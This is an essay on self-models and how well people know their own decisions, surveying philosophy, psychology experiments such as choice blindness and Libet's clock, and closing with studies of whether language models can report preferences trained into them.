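The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger gives self-models a much larger role. In *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, Metzinger (2008) argues that there are no selves, only organisms that their own brains represent. When you wake up, your brain activates a model of you as a whole, and you experience the conscious part of that model as yourself. Metzinger can deny that selves exist without denying that agents do, because the organism can be the agent.

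One of his examples is an amputee called Philip, who felt that his missing left arm was frozen in an awkward position. The neuropsychologist Vilayanur Ramachandran had him put his right hand in front of a mirror, so that he seemed to see both hands, and asked him to move them together. Philip then felt the missing arm move. His self-model contained an arm that his body lacked, and the reflection changed what that arm seemed to do.

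People don't experience any of this as a model. In *Precis of Being No One*, Metzinger calls a representation transparent if the system that has it can't recognise it as one. A pilot in a flight simulator knows the runway is only an image, but Philip couldn't experience his arm that way, even though he knew it was gone.

The model also represents the organism as directed at something. When the manager reaches for the cup, her experience includes herself going for the cup, as well as the hand and the cup. In the lecture *Being No One*, Metzinger (2004) explains the first-person perspective by this representation of oneself in relation to an object or goal. Because the representation is transparent, it seems to her that she simply is someone trying to get the cup.

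Metzinger claims that a conscious self-model helps an organism coordinate its senses with its movements, control its body as a whole and behave flexibly. A reflex can pull a hand off a hot stove, but carrying a hot pan across a crowded kitchen requires a person to keep track of both arms, her balance and where she is going. Metzinger adds that human beings can also think about having a perspective of their own, which most animals probably can't.

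His evidence supports a claim about how humans control complex actions. It doesn't show that every agent needs a self-model, still less a conscious one, and he allows that parts of the self-model can operate unconsciously. The headless frog that wipes acid off its knee must have some way of getting its foot to the right place, but it doesn't need to experience itself as doing so.

Metzinger (2017), in *The Problem of Mental Action*, discusses a model that comes closer to introspective access to decisions. He thinks people sometimes represent themselves as controlling their own thinking, as when someone forces herself to concentrate on a sum, but he considers mental action of this kind rare. If he is right, no such model is active during most of our ordinary actions.

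A self-model can also be useful without being accurate. The manager experiences herself as looking for experienced staff. This may help her organise her day, get through interviews and remember which advert she is working on, even though it misrepresents the goal of her hiring. Transparency may even make the mistake harder to notice, because she doesn't experience "I am looking for experience" as a claim about herself that needs checking.

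### Marta and François

Metzinger's organism represents itself *as itself*. The philosopher John Perry illustrated why this might matter with a story about following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag to tell him he was making a mess. Perry stopped only when he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn bag was making a mess, but he needed to think "*I* am making a mess" before he checked his own trolley. Many philosophers concluded that action depends on first-person thoughts.

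Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, apply a similar idea to responsibility. They imagine that Marta takes a substance that changes the colour of people's noses if they have COVID-19. She checks carefully in the mirror but misses the change because of a trick of the light, and sets off for the cinema. A neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19". If Marta doesn't realise that the neighbour means her, she knows that Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19 but not that *she* is. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller conclude that she isn't responsible for going there infected.

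Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller argue that no amount of impersonal information could fill this gap. Suppose the robots C3PO and R2D2 know every impersonal fact about the room they are in, including that C3PO is talking and R2D2 is beeping. C3PO still might not know "I am C3PO". Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think this is the main reason to doubt that AI systems could be responsible agents, since they see no obstacle in principle to a machine representing the consequences of its actions, the alternatives, and whether each is right or wrong.

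Marta may be innocent for a more ordinary reason, which is that she has information about a person under one name and fails to connect it with the person it is about. She could make the same mistake about someone else. Suppose she is driving a stranger to the cinema and hears someone shout, "Mr Ortiz is going to the cinema with COVID-19". If she doesn't know that her passenger is Mr Ortiz, we would excuse her for taking an infected man there, but the fact she is missing is about him. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller could reply that the driver still has to know "I am driving this man". That is true of Marta, but the original case was supposed to support that claim.

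Marta is also an agent, since she wants to see a film and is on her way to see it. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller's main conclusion is about responsible agency, but they also agree with Anscombe that someone acts intentionally only if she is aware of herself as doing what she does. Neither claim requires Marta to know why she chose the cinema over a concert.

Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, deny that action requires first-person thoughts at all. François is about to be shot and ducks under a table. The usual explanation is that he thinks "I am about to be shot", wants not to be shot and believes that he will be safe if he ducks. Cappelen and Dever offer an explanation without the word "I":

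1. François believes that François is about to be shot.
2. François wants François not to be shot.
3. François believes that if François ducks under the table, François will not be shot.
4. François ducks under the table.

The natural objection is that François may have forgotten that he is François, and then these beliefs wouldn't make him duck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Self-Consciousness* names José Luis Bermúdez as one philosopher who has tried to show that such explanations are incomplete.

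Cappelen and Dever answer by describing an agent for whom the explanation would be complete. The agent forms intentions about various people, such as that François duck or that Marie duck, and has an inventory of actions it can perform. It acts when an intention matches an action in the inventory, and otherwise does nothing. If the agent is François, his inventory includes "François ducks" but not "Marie ducks", so the intention that François duck makes him duck without his having to think that he is François.

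To refute the claim that action *must* involve first-person thoughts, they need only one possible agent that acts without them, and they don't claim that human beings work this way. They also imagine a god who carries out everyone's intentions. A helpful god sends François under the table as soon as François wants François to be safe. A second, fussier god waits until François thinks "I am François", and a third waits until François *knows* that François is in danger. The third god's condition doesn't show that all action requires knowledge, so the second god's condition doesn't show that all action requires first-person thoughts.

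According to a review of their earlier book, *The Inessential Indexical*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they also argue that Perry's cases show only that explanations of action depend on how the agent thinks of things. Someone who hears that the lottery winner is in danger won't warn her neighbour unless she knows that her neighbour is the lottery winner, but nobody infers from this that action requires a special kind of thought about neighbours.

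One of the weaker examples is a distracted chief executive called Jeeve Stobs, whose assistants read his intentions from brain monitors. When he wants to go to Palo Alto, they carry him to a car and drive him there, so the assistants are arguably the ones acting. The example of François and his inventory avoids this problem because he does the ducking himself.

It leaves open what connects "François ducks" to François's legs rather than Marie's. Something must, but it needn't be a representation. The frog's nerves run to its own legs, so it can't wipe another frog's knee by mistake, whether or not it can tell the two knees apart. Cappelen and Dever make a similar point about a demigod called Semiramis, who can produce beer just by intending to but can't produce biscuits. If she gets a shock whenever she intends to produce a biscuit, she may stop forming such intentions without forming any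 belief about the limits of her powers. So an agent's behaviour can fit its powers even if the agent doesn't represent them.

This makes a good case that not every possible agent needs first-person thoughts, though human beings may still need them for many actions. A man named François who has forgotten his own name will still duck if someone points a gun at him, so his action can't depend on a belief about François. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller acknowledge the stakes for their own argument, writing that if first-person representation is nothing special, people's reluctance to treat AI systems as moral agents isn't justified.

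### Whether robust agents must maintain a self

Sebastián has suggested that first-person representation may come from self-maintenance, the way living things keep up the conditions for their own survival. An argument from online forums about AI links self-maintenance to agency more directly. In a changing or hostile environment, no fixed plan works for long, so an agent must keep adapting. But thinking takes time and energy, so something must supply them and weigh their use against the benefits. A complex agent also consists of many simpler parts that could interfere with one another. According to the argument, the agent can therefore remain robust only if it actively maintains a "self" that is distinct from its environment and keeps its parts working together.

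The forum argument relies mainly on analogies. A bacterium keeps the concentration of ions inside it steady while its surroundings change. A company employs people partly because negotiating a separate contract for every task would cost too much. Cells may have joined to form bodies because copies of themselves were more predictable neighbours than the outside world. Its prediction for AI systems is that the more capable and autonomous they become, the harder it will be for them to do without a distinction between "I" and "not I".

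These analogies give some reason to expect that robust agents will maintain a boundary, but an agent can maintain a boundary without representing it. The bacterium has no nervous system and can regulate its ions without a model of where it ends. Even if a more complex agent does need such a model, the model would cover its body, powers and resources, and not necessarily its reasons for its decisions. A company can have records of its budget and staff without any record of why its board preferred one merger to another. The conclusion is also only about *robust* agency, so it doesn't exclude a simple agent that copes with only a few kinds of obstacle.

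Competition is a better reason to think that agents need to know about their own decisions. According to the forum argument, players in games of strategy must predict their opponents while remaining hard to predict themselves. Suppose a poker player bluffs more often after losing a hand. If her opponents have noticed and she hasn't, she will lose money until she finds out. She needs a self-model that covers how she decides, but she could build it from a record of her past hands, just as the manager could build one from her hiring record.

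## Experiments on what people know about their own choices

The poker player can discover from her past hands that she bluffs more after losing, but only if it occurs to her to look. Psychologists have tried to find out how often people are wrong about themselves in this way. Some experimenters influence people's choices, or work out what influenced them, and compare that influence with the reasons people give. Others ask people when they decided to move and compare their answers with recordings of their brain activity.

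### Stockings, detergent and two cords

In one experiment, 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports that people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, almost everyone said no.

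Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes that lead from a stimulus to a choice. They suggested that someone who explains her own choice looks for a plausible cause, much as she would when explaining another person's. If the real cause happens to be plausible, she gets it right. On this view, the manager who favours the young says she hires for experience because managers are supposed to look for it.

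Some of their best evidence comes from research by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. No matter how the researchers asked, participants denied that the other people had influenced them. Latané and Darley then described the experiments to people who hadn't taken part, and these people predicted that bystanders would make no difference. We would expect this if both groups were relying on the same theory about what makes people help.

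In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon", which the researchers hoped would make them think of Tide when they later had to name a detergent. The pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could remember nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

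When the researchers asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students said that the words had probably influenced them. But these weren't reliably the students who had been influenced. Suppose 8 out of 40 students name Tide after learning the pair, compared with 4 out of 40 who haven't learned it. The pair has influenced about four people. If six say it influenced them, at least two are wrong. Nisbett and Wilson divided the number who reported an influence by the estimated number who were influenced, which gives 150% in this example. Their results for the eight target words ranged from 0% to 244%.

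They also describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. Each time they succeeded, he told them to do it a different way. Most people missed the hardest solution until Maier casually set one cord in motion. They then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds of his hint. Fewer than a third said the hint had helped, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which was a useless hint, and all of them credited that hint instead.

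These experiments test access to the process behind a choice. Maier's participants knew that they were swinging a cord and that they were doing it to tie the two cords together, but they didn't know what had given them the idea. They were clearly acting on a goal, since they found a new means whenever Maier ruled out the last one. The people who chose stockings were likewise trying to pick the best pair, and would presumably have avoided a pair with a hole in it.

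The stocking experiment may not show that people were wrong about their reasons. Suppose someone compares each pair with the best one so far and prefers the newer pair whenever she can't tell them apart. She will choose the pair on the far right, but only because she came to it last. If she says that it seemed the best, she is describing her comparisons more or less correctly, but she has missed her rule for breaking ties. Nisbett and Wilson consider a similar explanation, that shoppers have a habit of holding off on the first things they see.

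The halo effect is harder to explain away. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. In one version he was warm and enthusiastic, and in the other he was rigid and distrustful. Most students who saw the warm version found his accent and appearance attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Yet students who disliked him said that his accent and appearance had made them like him less, when in fact their dislike of him had made them dislike his accent and appearance. The manager could make the same kind of mistake if her liking for Ben made his three years in the job look like five.

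Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that they were bad at this, because most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect. That makes it less likely that they rigged the results, but their situations may still not be typical of everyday choices. The stocking experiment also can't show which people the position influenced, because some of those who took the pair on the right would have taken it anyway.

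### Explaining what the other hemisphere did

With some neurological patients, experimenters know exactly what started a particular action. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of nerve fibres connecting the brain's two hemispheres. In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech. Each hemisphere receives visual information from the opposite side and mainly controls the opposite hand. An experimenter can therefore show such a patient something that reaches the right hemisphere but not the one that controls speech.

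In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the left hemisphere of a patient known as P.S. and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. They asked him to point to pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. P.S. explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. In another test, the experimenters showed the command "walk" to a patient's right hemisphere. He got up, and when they asked why, he said he was going to get a Coke. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, Gazzaniga hypothesised that an "interpreter" in the left frontal cortex tries to make sense of things, even if it gets the reasons wrong.

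P.S. has access to his act, since he can see his hand on the picture of the shovel, but not to the reason for it. Choosing the shovel still seems to serve a goal, because it is a good answer to the task given the scene his right hemisphere saw. It is less clear whether P.S. chose it or only part of him did. The walking patient gives weaker evidence of a goal, because he could simply have responded to a word. If he then buys a Coke, he acts on a goal he acquired by inventing an explanation. Velleman's robot similarly goes to the closet because it has said it will.

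These patients show that someone can fluently invent a reason without any sense of guessing, but not how often other people do this. The operation removed the usual route by which the speaking hemisphere would have learned about the snow, so P.S. may have had to rely on interpretation much more than most people do.

### Defending a choice one did not make

People with intact brains can also give reasons for choices they didn't make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons behind the choice. In three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

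Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even people who had unlimited time and saw faces that looked quite different noticed no more than 27%. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006), a later reply to critics, presented it as a way to take up Nisbett and Wilson's work, which was famous but had no active research programme. One advantage over the stocking experiment is that the experimenter knows which individuals are explaining a choice they didn't make.

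Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found explanations for the swapped ones just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations for the rest. Some explanations could only be about the photograph in the participant's hand. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might praise the dark hair of the woman in the swapped photograph. Others could only be about the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had liked her smile. So at least some people still had part of their real reason in mind.

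The experiment mainly tests whether people know which face they chose. It tells us less about whether they know why, because the swap happens after the choice. A participant could have chosen the blonde woman for her smile, known it at the time and forgotten it a few seconds later. But forgetting probably doesn't fully explain the results. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* argues against that explanation and cites studies that found choice blindness in consumer preferences, moral decisions and reports of symptoms. Either way, participants acted on a goal when they pointed to the face they found more attractive.

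A participant who says nothing about a swap may still have noticed it. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that people were just afraid to say something odd was going on. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues doubted this and looked for signs of unspoken detection in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025). They asked 41 people to choose between photographs on a computer, swapped the result in eight of 30 trials and measured pupil size, because pupils widen when people are surprised.

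While explaining their choices, these participants mentioned 185 of 328 swaps, or 56%. Afterwards the researchers told them about the swaps and asked which pairs were affected. They correctly picked out 277, or 84%, including 115 of 135 that they had not mentioned at the time. They could have worked some of these out in retrospect, but their pupils had also widened when the wrong picture appeared, even when they did not mention it.

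Ten participants never mentioned a swap. Nine of them said afterwards that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. People who knowingly make up reasons are playing along, not confabulating in the sense used here, because a confabulated account is sincere.

At the first swap in Grassi and colleagues' experiment, only 10 of the 41 participants said anything, whereas 31 picked it out later. The 13% in Johansson's original experiment is therefore better read as a minimum, since more people may have noticed and we can't tell how many. But Grassi and colleagues used no sleight of hand, showed each picture for five seconds before anyone had to speak, and swapped more pictures. All of this should make swaps easier to notice, so their result doesn't show that Johansson's participants were playing along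 too.

People can also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that participants confidently rejected a face they had wanted when they had reached it by the wrong movement. Participants seem to have trusted their record of what their hand was supposed to do over their record of which face they preferred. So someone can track her own act well and still be wrong about whether it got her what she wanted.

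In 2013 the French researcher Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but for some of the choices an interviewer guided the participant through a detailed description of how she had chosen. With this help, people detected the swap in 80% of cases. Petitmengin concluded that we are usually unaware of our decision processes but can gain access to them with the right method. Her result is encouraging but doesn't quite establish this, because a participant only needs to remember which face she picked to detect a swap. Talking about the choice at length would help her remember the face even if part of her description were wrong.

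### Comparing people's reports with their choices

Most of these experiments look for mistakes people make about their own choices in unusual conditions. Morris and colleagues instead tested how well people know how they choose when they compare the features of homes or films. They recruited about 300 people for each of three studies and had each person make 100 choices. They told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

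The weights that people reported matched the weights in their choices well, but there might be dull reasons for this. In the two studies of homes, about half of the participants relied on a single feature, so they only had to name it. When Morris and colleagues left these people out, the average correlations fell only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. Participants might also have worked out their weights from their own choices, as the manager could from her records. To test this, the researchers showed each participant's choices to another person, whom they paid to estimate the weights accurately:

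| Who reported the weights | Average correlation, homes | Average correlation, films |
|---|---|---|
| The person who made the choices | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| A paid observer who saw the choices | 0.63 | 0.32 |

So people know something about their own choices that an observer can't easily learn by watching them. Experts didn't expect this. When Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80. Senior academics were furthest off, with an average prediction of 0.32.

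The comparison doesn't prove that participants introspected. They could have remembered how they chose a flat last year, or already known that they hate small rooms. But participants with more experience of choosing homes or films weren't more accurate, and neither were observers who were demographically similar to the person they were judging. Morris and colleagues suggest a stronger test, in which researchers change how participants choose in a way the participants wouldn't predict and see whether their reports change too.

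These studies test whether people have access to their goals, using the weights they give to different features, and to their decision process, using their method of choosing. Participants plainly acted on goals. In the film study, they had to watch the trailer of a film they had picked. The results are also compatible with much of what Nisbett and Wilson found. A person might know that she cares more about the kitchen than about traffic without knowing that she tends to prefer whichever home she sees last.

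In a student thesis about food, Farber (2026) reports much worse self-knowledge. Only 12.9% of his 471 participants ranked first the attribute that seemed to matter most in their choices. With nine attributes, random guessing would get about 11%. But he inferred what mattered to each person from 27 choices. Morris and colleagues found in simulations that they needed a large number, and used 100. If his estimates were poor, even people with perfect self-knowledge would often have failed to match them.

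It is hard to know how the manager would do in a study like this. Nobody would list age beside "experience" in a table and ask her to consider both. She also has a motive not to find out that she favours the young, and not to admit it if she finds out. Morris and colleagues warn that both motives could make people less accurate about choices that involve other people. They also found that accuracy differed greatly between individuals and that questionnaires about introspection didn't predict these differences, so we could infer little from the manager's confidence in her self-knowledge. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* proposes to test whether training people to attend to their own thinking would make their reports match their choices more closely.

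### Carruthers on reading one's own mind

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that we know our own decisions by interpretation. He holds that people use a single mental faculty to work out what anyone, including themselves, believes, wants or intends. This faculty has no direct access to beliefs or decisions, so it has to rely on what a person can sense, such as her own behaviour and surroundings.

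A person interpreting herself has extra evidence, because she can also sense her feelings, mental images and inner speech. If the words "time to go" run through her head at a party, she takes herself to have decided to leave, much as she would if a friend said them aloud. She does this so quickly, and with so little awareness, that she seems to be observing the decision directly.

Carruthers relies heavily on cases of confabulation. If people normally had direct access to their reasons, we might expect P.S. to notice that he lacked it when he explained the shovel. He noticed nothing unusual. One could reply that people look directly at their reasons when they can and interpret when they can't, without being able to tell which they are doing. Carruthers thinks this is needlessly complicated, since interpretation alone would explain both the correct reports and the false ones.

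Morris and colleagues found that people knew their own weights better than observers did. This seems to count against Carruthers, but he can reply that participants interpreted themselves in the same way the observers did, with better evidence. The observers saw only the choices, while a participant could also draw on her disappointment and on thoughts such as "not another tiny kitchen". A fairer comparison would let the observers listen to participants thinking aloud. If the observers still did worse, the result would be harder for Carruthers to explain.

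If Carruthers is right, whether people have introspective access to their decisions depends on what "introspective access" means. A person can hear her own inner speech, which an outsider can't, but she infers her decision from it as an outsider would if he could hear it.

He also argues that inner speech can't itself be a decision. Suppose Nora says "I'll resign" in her head. The words will lead her to resign only if she also wants to do what she has told herself she will do. A real decision would settle the matter without that further desire. Carruthers concludes that we do make decisions, but that all of them are unconscious. If he is right, anyone who thinks that acting on a goal always requires direct access to it would have to say that nobody has ever acted on a goal.

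### Does unconscious deliberation work better?

Rosenthal infers from Nisbett and Wilson's results that being conscious of our thinking isn't what makes it rational, since people often believe they followed one line of thought when another guided their choice. Morris and colleagues found that people's reports were accurate, but this doesn't refute him, because people could be conscious of how much weight they gave each factor without choosing any better for it.

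His argument is weaker where it relies on Ap Dijksterhuis's research on unconscious deliberation. In a typical experiment, participants read a dozen facts about each of four cars. Some then thought about the cars for a few minutes while others solved anagrams, and the anagram group picked the best car more often. Other researchers had trouble repeating this result. In 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and his colleagues tried to replicate it with 399 participants, under the conditions that were supposed to favour the effect, and found no advantage for the distracted group. They also reviewed the earlier studies and found that the positive results came from small samples.

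These failures remove the evidence that unconscious deliberation is superior. They also raise doubt about whether it took place at all, because the distracted participants could have formed a preference while reading about the cars and remembered it after the anagrams. The distraction experiments test the quality of people's choices rather than their access to them, and participants in both groups were trying to pick a good car.

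### Libet's clock

In 1983 the American physiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked a small group of students to move whenever they felt like it and to report when they had first felt the urge to move. The students timed the urge by watching a spot that went round a dial every 2.56 seconds. Electrodes on their scalps recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes voluntary movements.

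When the students hadn't planned ahead, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before their muscles became active. On average, they reported feeling the urge to move about 200 milliseconds before their muscles became active. So their brains seemed to start preparing the movement about a third of a second before they were aware of wanting to make it.

The experiment tests access to one part of the process, the moment when the volition occurs. The students knew what they were doing and why, since they had agreed to follow the instructions, and no one thought they had moved their wrists for some other reason. Their goal was to take part in the experiment, and moving at any moment would have served it.

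The reported times are also doubtful. In 2009 William Banks and Eve Isham asked people to press a button and played a tone up to 60 milliseconds afterwards. The later the tone, the later people said they had decided to press. The tone can't have changed the time of a decision already made, so people must have been working out when they had decided partly from what happened next. This fits Carruthers's view rather well.

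Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer refined Libet's experiment in 1999. They reasoned that if a brain event makes people aware of an urge, it should happen earlier whenever they become aware earlier. The onset of the readiness potential didn't vary in this way, but the onset of another signal did. This signal appears when the brain starts preparing one hand rather than the other. Awareness therefore seemed to come from selecting a particular movement, not from preparing to move in general. In 2013 Alexander Schlegel and his colleagues repeated the comparison and found that neither signal varied with the reported time of awareness, so that conclusion is now less secure.

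### Two readings of the delay

Rosenthal identifies the readiness potential with the volition itself, before it becomes conscious. The volition starts the movement and, a little later, causes the higher-order thought that makes the person conscious of it. His theory leads us to expect some delay, because it treats the volition and the thought as separate states. He suspects that the same thing happens in reasoning, where each thought leads to the next before we become conscious of it.

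The American psychologist Daniel Wegner thought that the feeling of willing an action doesn't cause it. He argued that unconscious processes produce both the action and the thought about it, and that we feel we willed the action when the thought comes just before the action and matches it, and no other cause is obvious. The feeling is useful because we can usually rely on it to identify which events we caused.

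In an experiment by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, a participant and another person moved a cursor together over pictures of small objects and stopped every half minute or so. The other person secretly worked for the experimenters and sometimes forced a stop on a particular object, such as a swan. The participant was more likely to say she had meant to stop there if she had heard the word "swan" in her headphones a few seconds before the stop than if she had heard it much earlier or just afterwards.

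The experiment tests access to the act, because participants were judging whether the stop was theirs. It shows that people can feel they intended something they didn't do. Participants still acted on a goal when they moved the cursor and looked for a place to stop. A mistaken feeling of intention also doesn't show that intentions have no effect when people do act on them.

Rosenthal agrees with Wegner that becoming conscious of a volition doesn't start the movement. But he points out that Wegner overlooks a simpler possibility, that the volition itself, before it becomes conscious, causes both the action and the awareness of willing it. If so, the person's decision does cause her action, although she learns of the decision late. Rosenthal also doubts that volitions become conscious so that we can know which actions are ours. An unconscious volition could carry the same information, so Wegner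 would still have to explain why it is useful for that information to be conscious.

The timing results can't show which of the two accounts is right, since both put the cause before the awareness. The accounts differ on whether the early brain event counts as a volition. That depends on what the event does, particularly whether it settles that the person will move.

Libet thought consciousness still had a role, because people could call off a movement after becoming aware of the urge to make it. Rosenthal replies that Libet offers no evidence to rule out that the decision to stop also begins unconsciously, as the movement does.

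### Noise that looks like a decision

In 2012 the neuroscientist Aaron Schurger and his colleagues offered an explanation of the readiness potential on which most of it isn't a decision at all. They supposed that activity in the motor system goes up and down at random, and that a movement follows when it crosses a threshold. In each short interval Δt, the activity *x* changes by

(*I* − *kx*)Δt + random noise

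Here *I* is a steady push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to move at some point, and *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away. Without noise, the activity would settle at *I*/*k*, where the push and the leak are equal. If *I* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.5, this level is 0.2. With a threshold of 0.3, the push alone would never produce a movement, and the person would move only when noise raised the activity to the threshold.

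Experimenters find the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging them. Here are three invented runs, lined up at the moment when each crosses the threshold:

| | 4 steps before | 3 steps before | 2 steps before | 1 step before | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Run 2 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
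| Run 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The average climbs smoothly because we selected only stretches that ended in a crossing. The climb doesn't show that the brain was working towards a movement from the start. In the first run, activity fell between the first two steps, and nothing at that point had settled that a movement would follow.

Schurger's team tested the idea by sometimes interrupting people with a click at a random moment and asking them to move as fast as they could. People couldn't prepare for the clicks, yet a slow drift like the readiness potential came before their fastest responses. This makes sense if brain activity drifts up and down anyway, and people respond fastest to clicks that come when that activity is already close to the threshold.

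On this model, the best candidate for the decision is the crossing of the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement. People report feeling the urge at close to the same time, and their reports are too unreliable to show which comes first. Rosenthal could identify the volition with the crossing instead of the whole build-up. He could still be right that it becomes conscious after it occurs, but Libet's gap of a third of a second would no longer be evidence for this. Wegner would lose the same evidence, though his experiment with the cursor doesn't depend on the readiness potential.

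### Choices that matter

Libet's students had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, which is unusual for a decision. In 2019 Uri Maoz and his colleagues compared such choices with choices that had consequences. Eighteen people saw pairs of charities and pressed a button to choose one from each pair. In some trials, their choice could determine which charity received $1,000. In others, both charities would receive $500 whichever button they pressed. The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was absent, or at least much weaker, before the ones that mattered.

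Schurger's model helps explain this. When a person has no reason to prefer either option, noise can determine the choice. When she cares which charity gets the money, her reasons drive the choice and noise matters less. The result doesn't show that conscious thought causes consequential choices, because some other unconscious process could still come first. The experiment measured brain activity, not what people knew about their decisions, so it doesn't test their access to the act, the goal or the process. But participants acted on a more definite goal when the choice mattered, since they were trying to get money to their preferred charity.

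Libet's students, too, had a reason for deciding to take part. In *Conscious Intentions*, Pacherie discusses Bratman's distinction between future-directed intentions, which let people plan and coordinate what they do, and present-directed intentions, which guide the action when the time comes. The students formed a future-directed intention when they heard the instructions, and they could have reported it accurately. At most, Libet timed their present-directed intentions.

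The manager's decision to hire Ben is more like the choice between charities. She compares applicants over several days, and it matters to her whom she hires. Even if she knew to the millisecond when she made up her mind, she could still believe that she chose him for his experience.

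## Experiments on what language models report about their own choices

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers can try to give it a preference and then test whether it can report that preference, which nobody can do with the manager and her preference for youth. They can train the model to weigh the factors in a choice by amounts picked at random, so they know what preference it was meant to learn. They can then ask about the preference in a fresh conversation, where the model has no record of its choices. They can also change the model's internal activity while it answers and see whether the answer changes.

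### Training a preference into a model

Plunkett and colleagues used 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, and for each attribute the researchers drew a random weight between -100 and 100. Suppose Thor's weights and two refrigerators look like this, with each attribute scored from 0 to 1:

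| Attribute | Thor's weight | Refrigerator A | Refrigerator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Price | -50 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Capacity | 20 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Energy use | -30 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Length of warranty | 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The weighted scores add up to 51 for A and 24 for B, so Thor chooses A, the loud, expensive refrigerator. The weights were random so that common sense about refrigerators would not help anyone guess the choice.

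The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing them the weights. They then estimated the weights behind each model's new choices. These revealed weights matched the intended ones closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it was weighting the attributes, but not what it would choose. The reports matched the revealed weights moderately well:

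| Whose reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, before any of this training | 0.10 | -0.01 |
| The model trained on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model, trained on correct reports as well | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. This training also improved reports about preferences the researchers hadn't trained into the models. When GPT-4o chose cereal as Jean Valjean, for instance, it relied on tastes it already associated with him. For new characters like him, the correlation between its reports and choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71.

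Training on Thor's choices could separately have taught a model to describe him as someone who likes loud refrigerators, so Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected.

### Choices that improve before reports do

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of models whose inner workings anyone can examine. They again used 100 characters, five attributes and training on choices only. This time they also tested the largest model, which has 32 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, at different points in its training:

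| Point in training | Match between choices and intended weights | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | about 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At step 1,000 the model was already choosing much as the characters should, but its reports were only weakly related to its choices. By step 3,000 the reports were accurate, although nobody had trained the model to report its choices accurately.

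The low figure probably isn't a measurement error. The researchers estimated the weights from only 16 decisions per character, compared with 100 in the human studies, but they could see how strongly the model leaned towards each option. A 98% preference for A is more informative than a 52% one. The same method later gave 0.83. The low figure is an average, though, and the model did much better on some characters than on others.

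Smaller models learned to choose about as well as the largest one, but their reports never became accurate. Before the training, every model except the smallest had reported its weights better than chance. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that both the choices and the reports were then based on common sense. Training on random preferences changed the choices, but the reports didn't change to match. In two of the models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation between reports and choices became negative, which the researchers can't fully explain.

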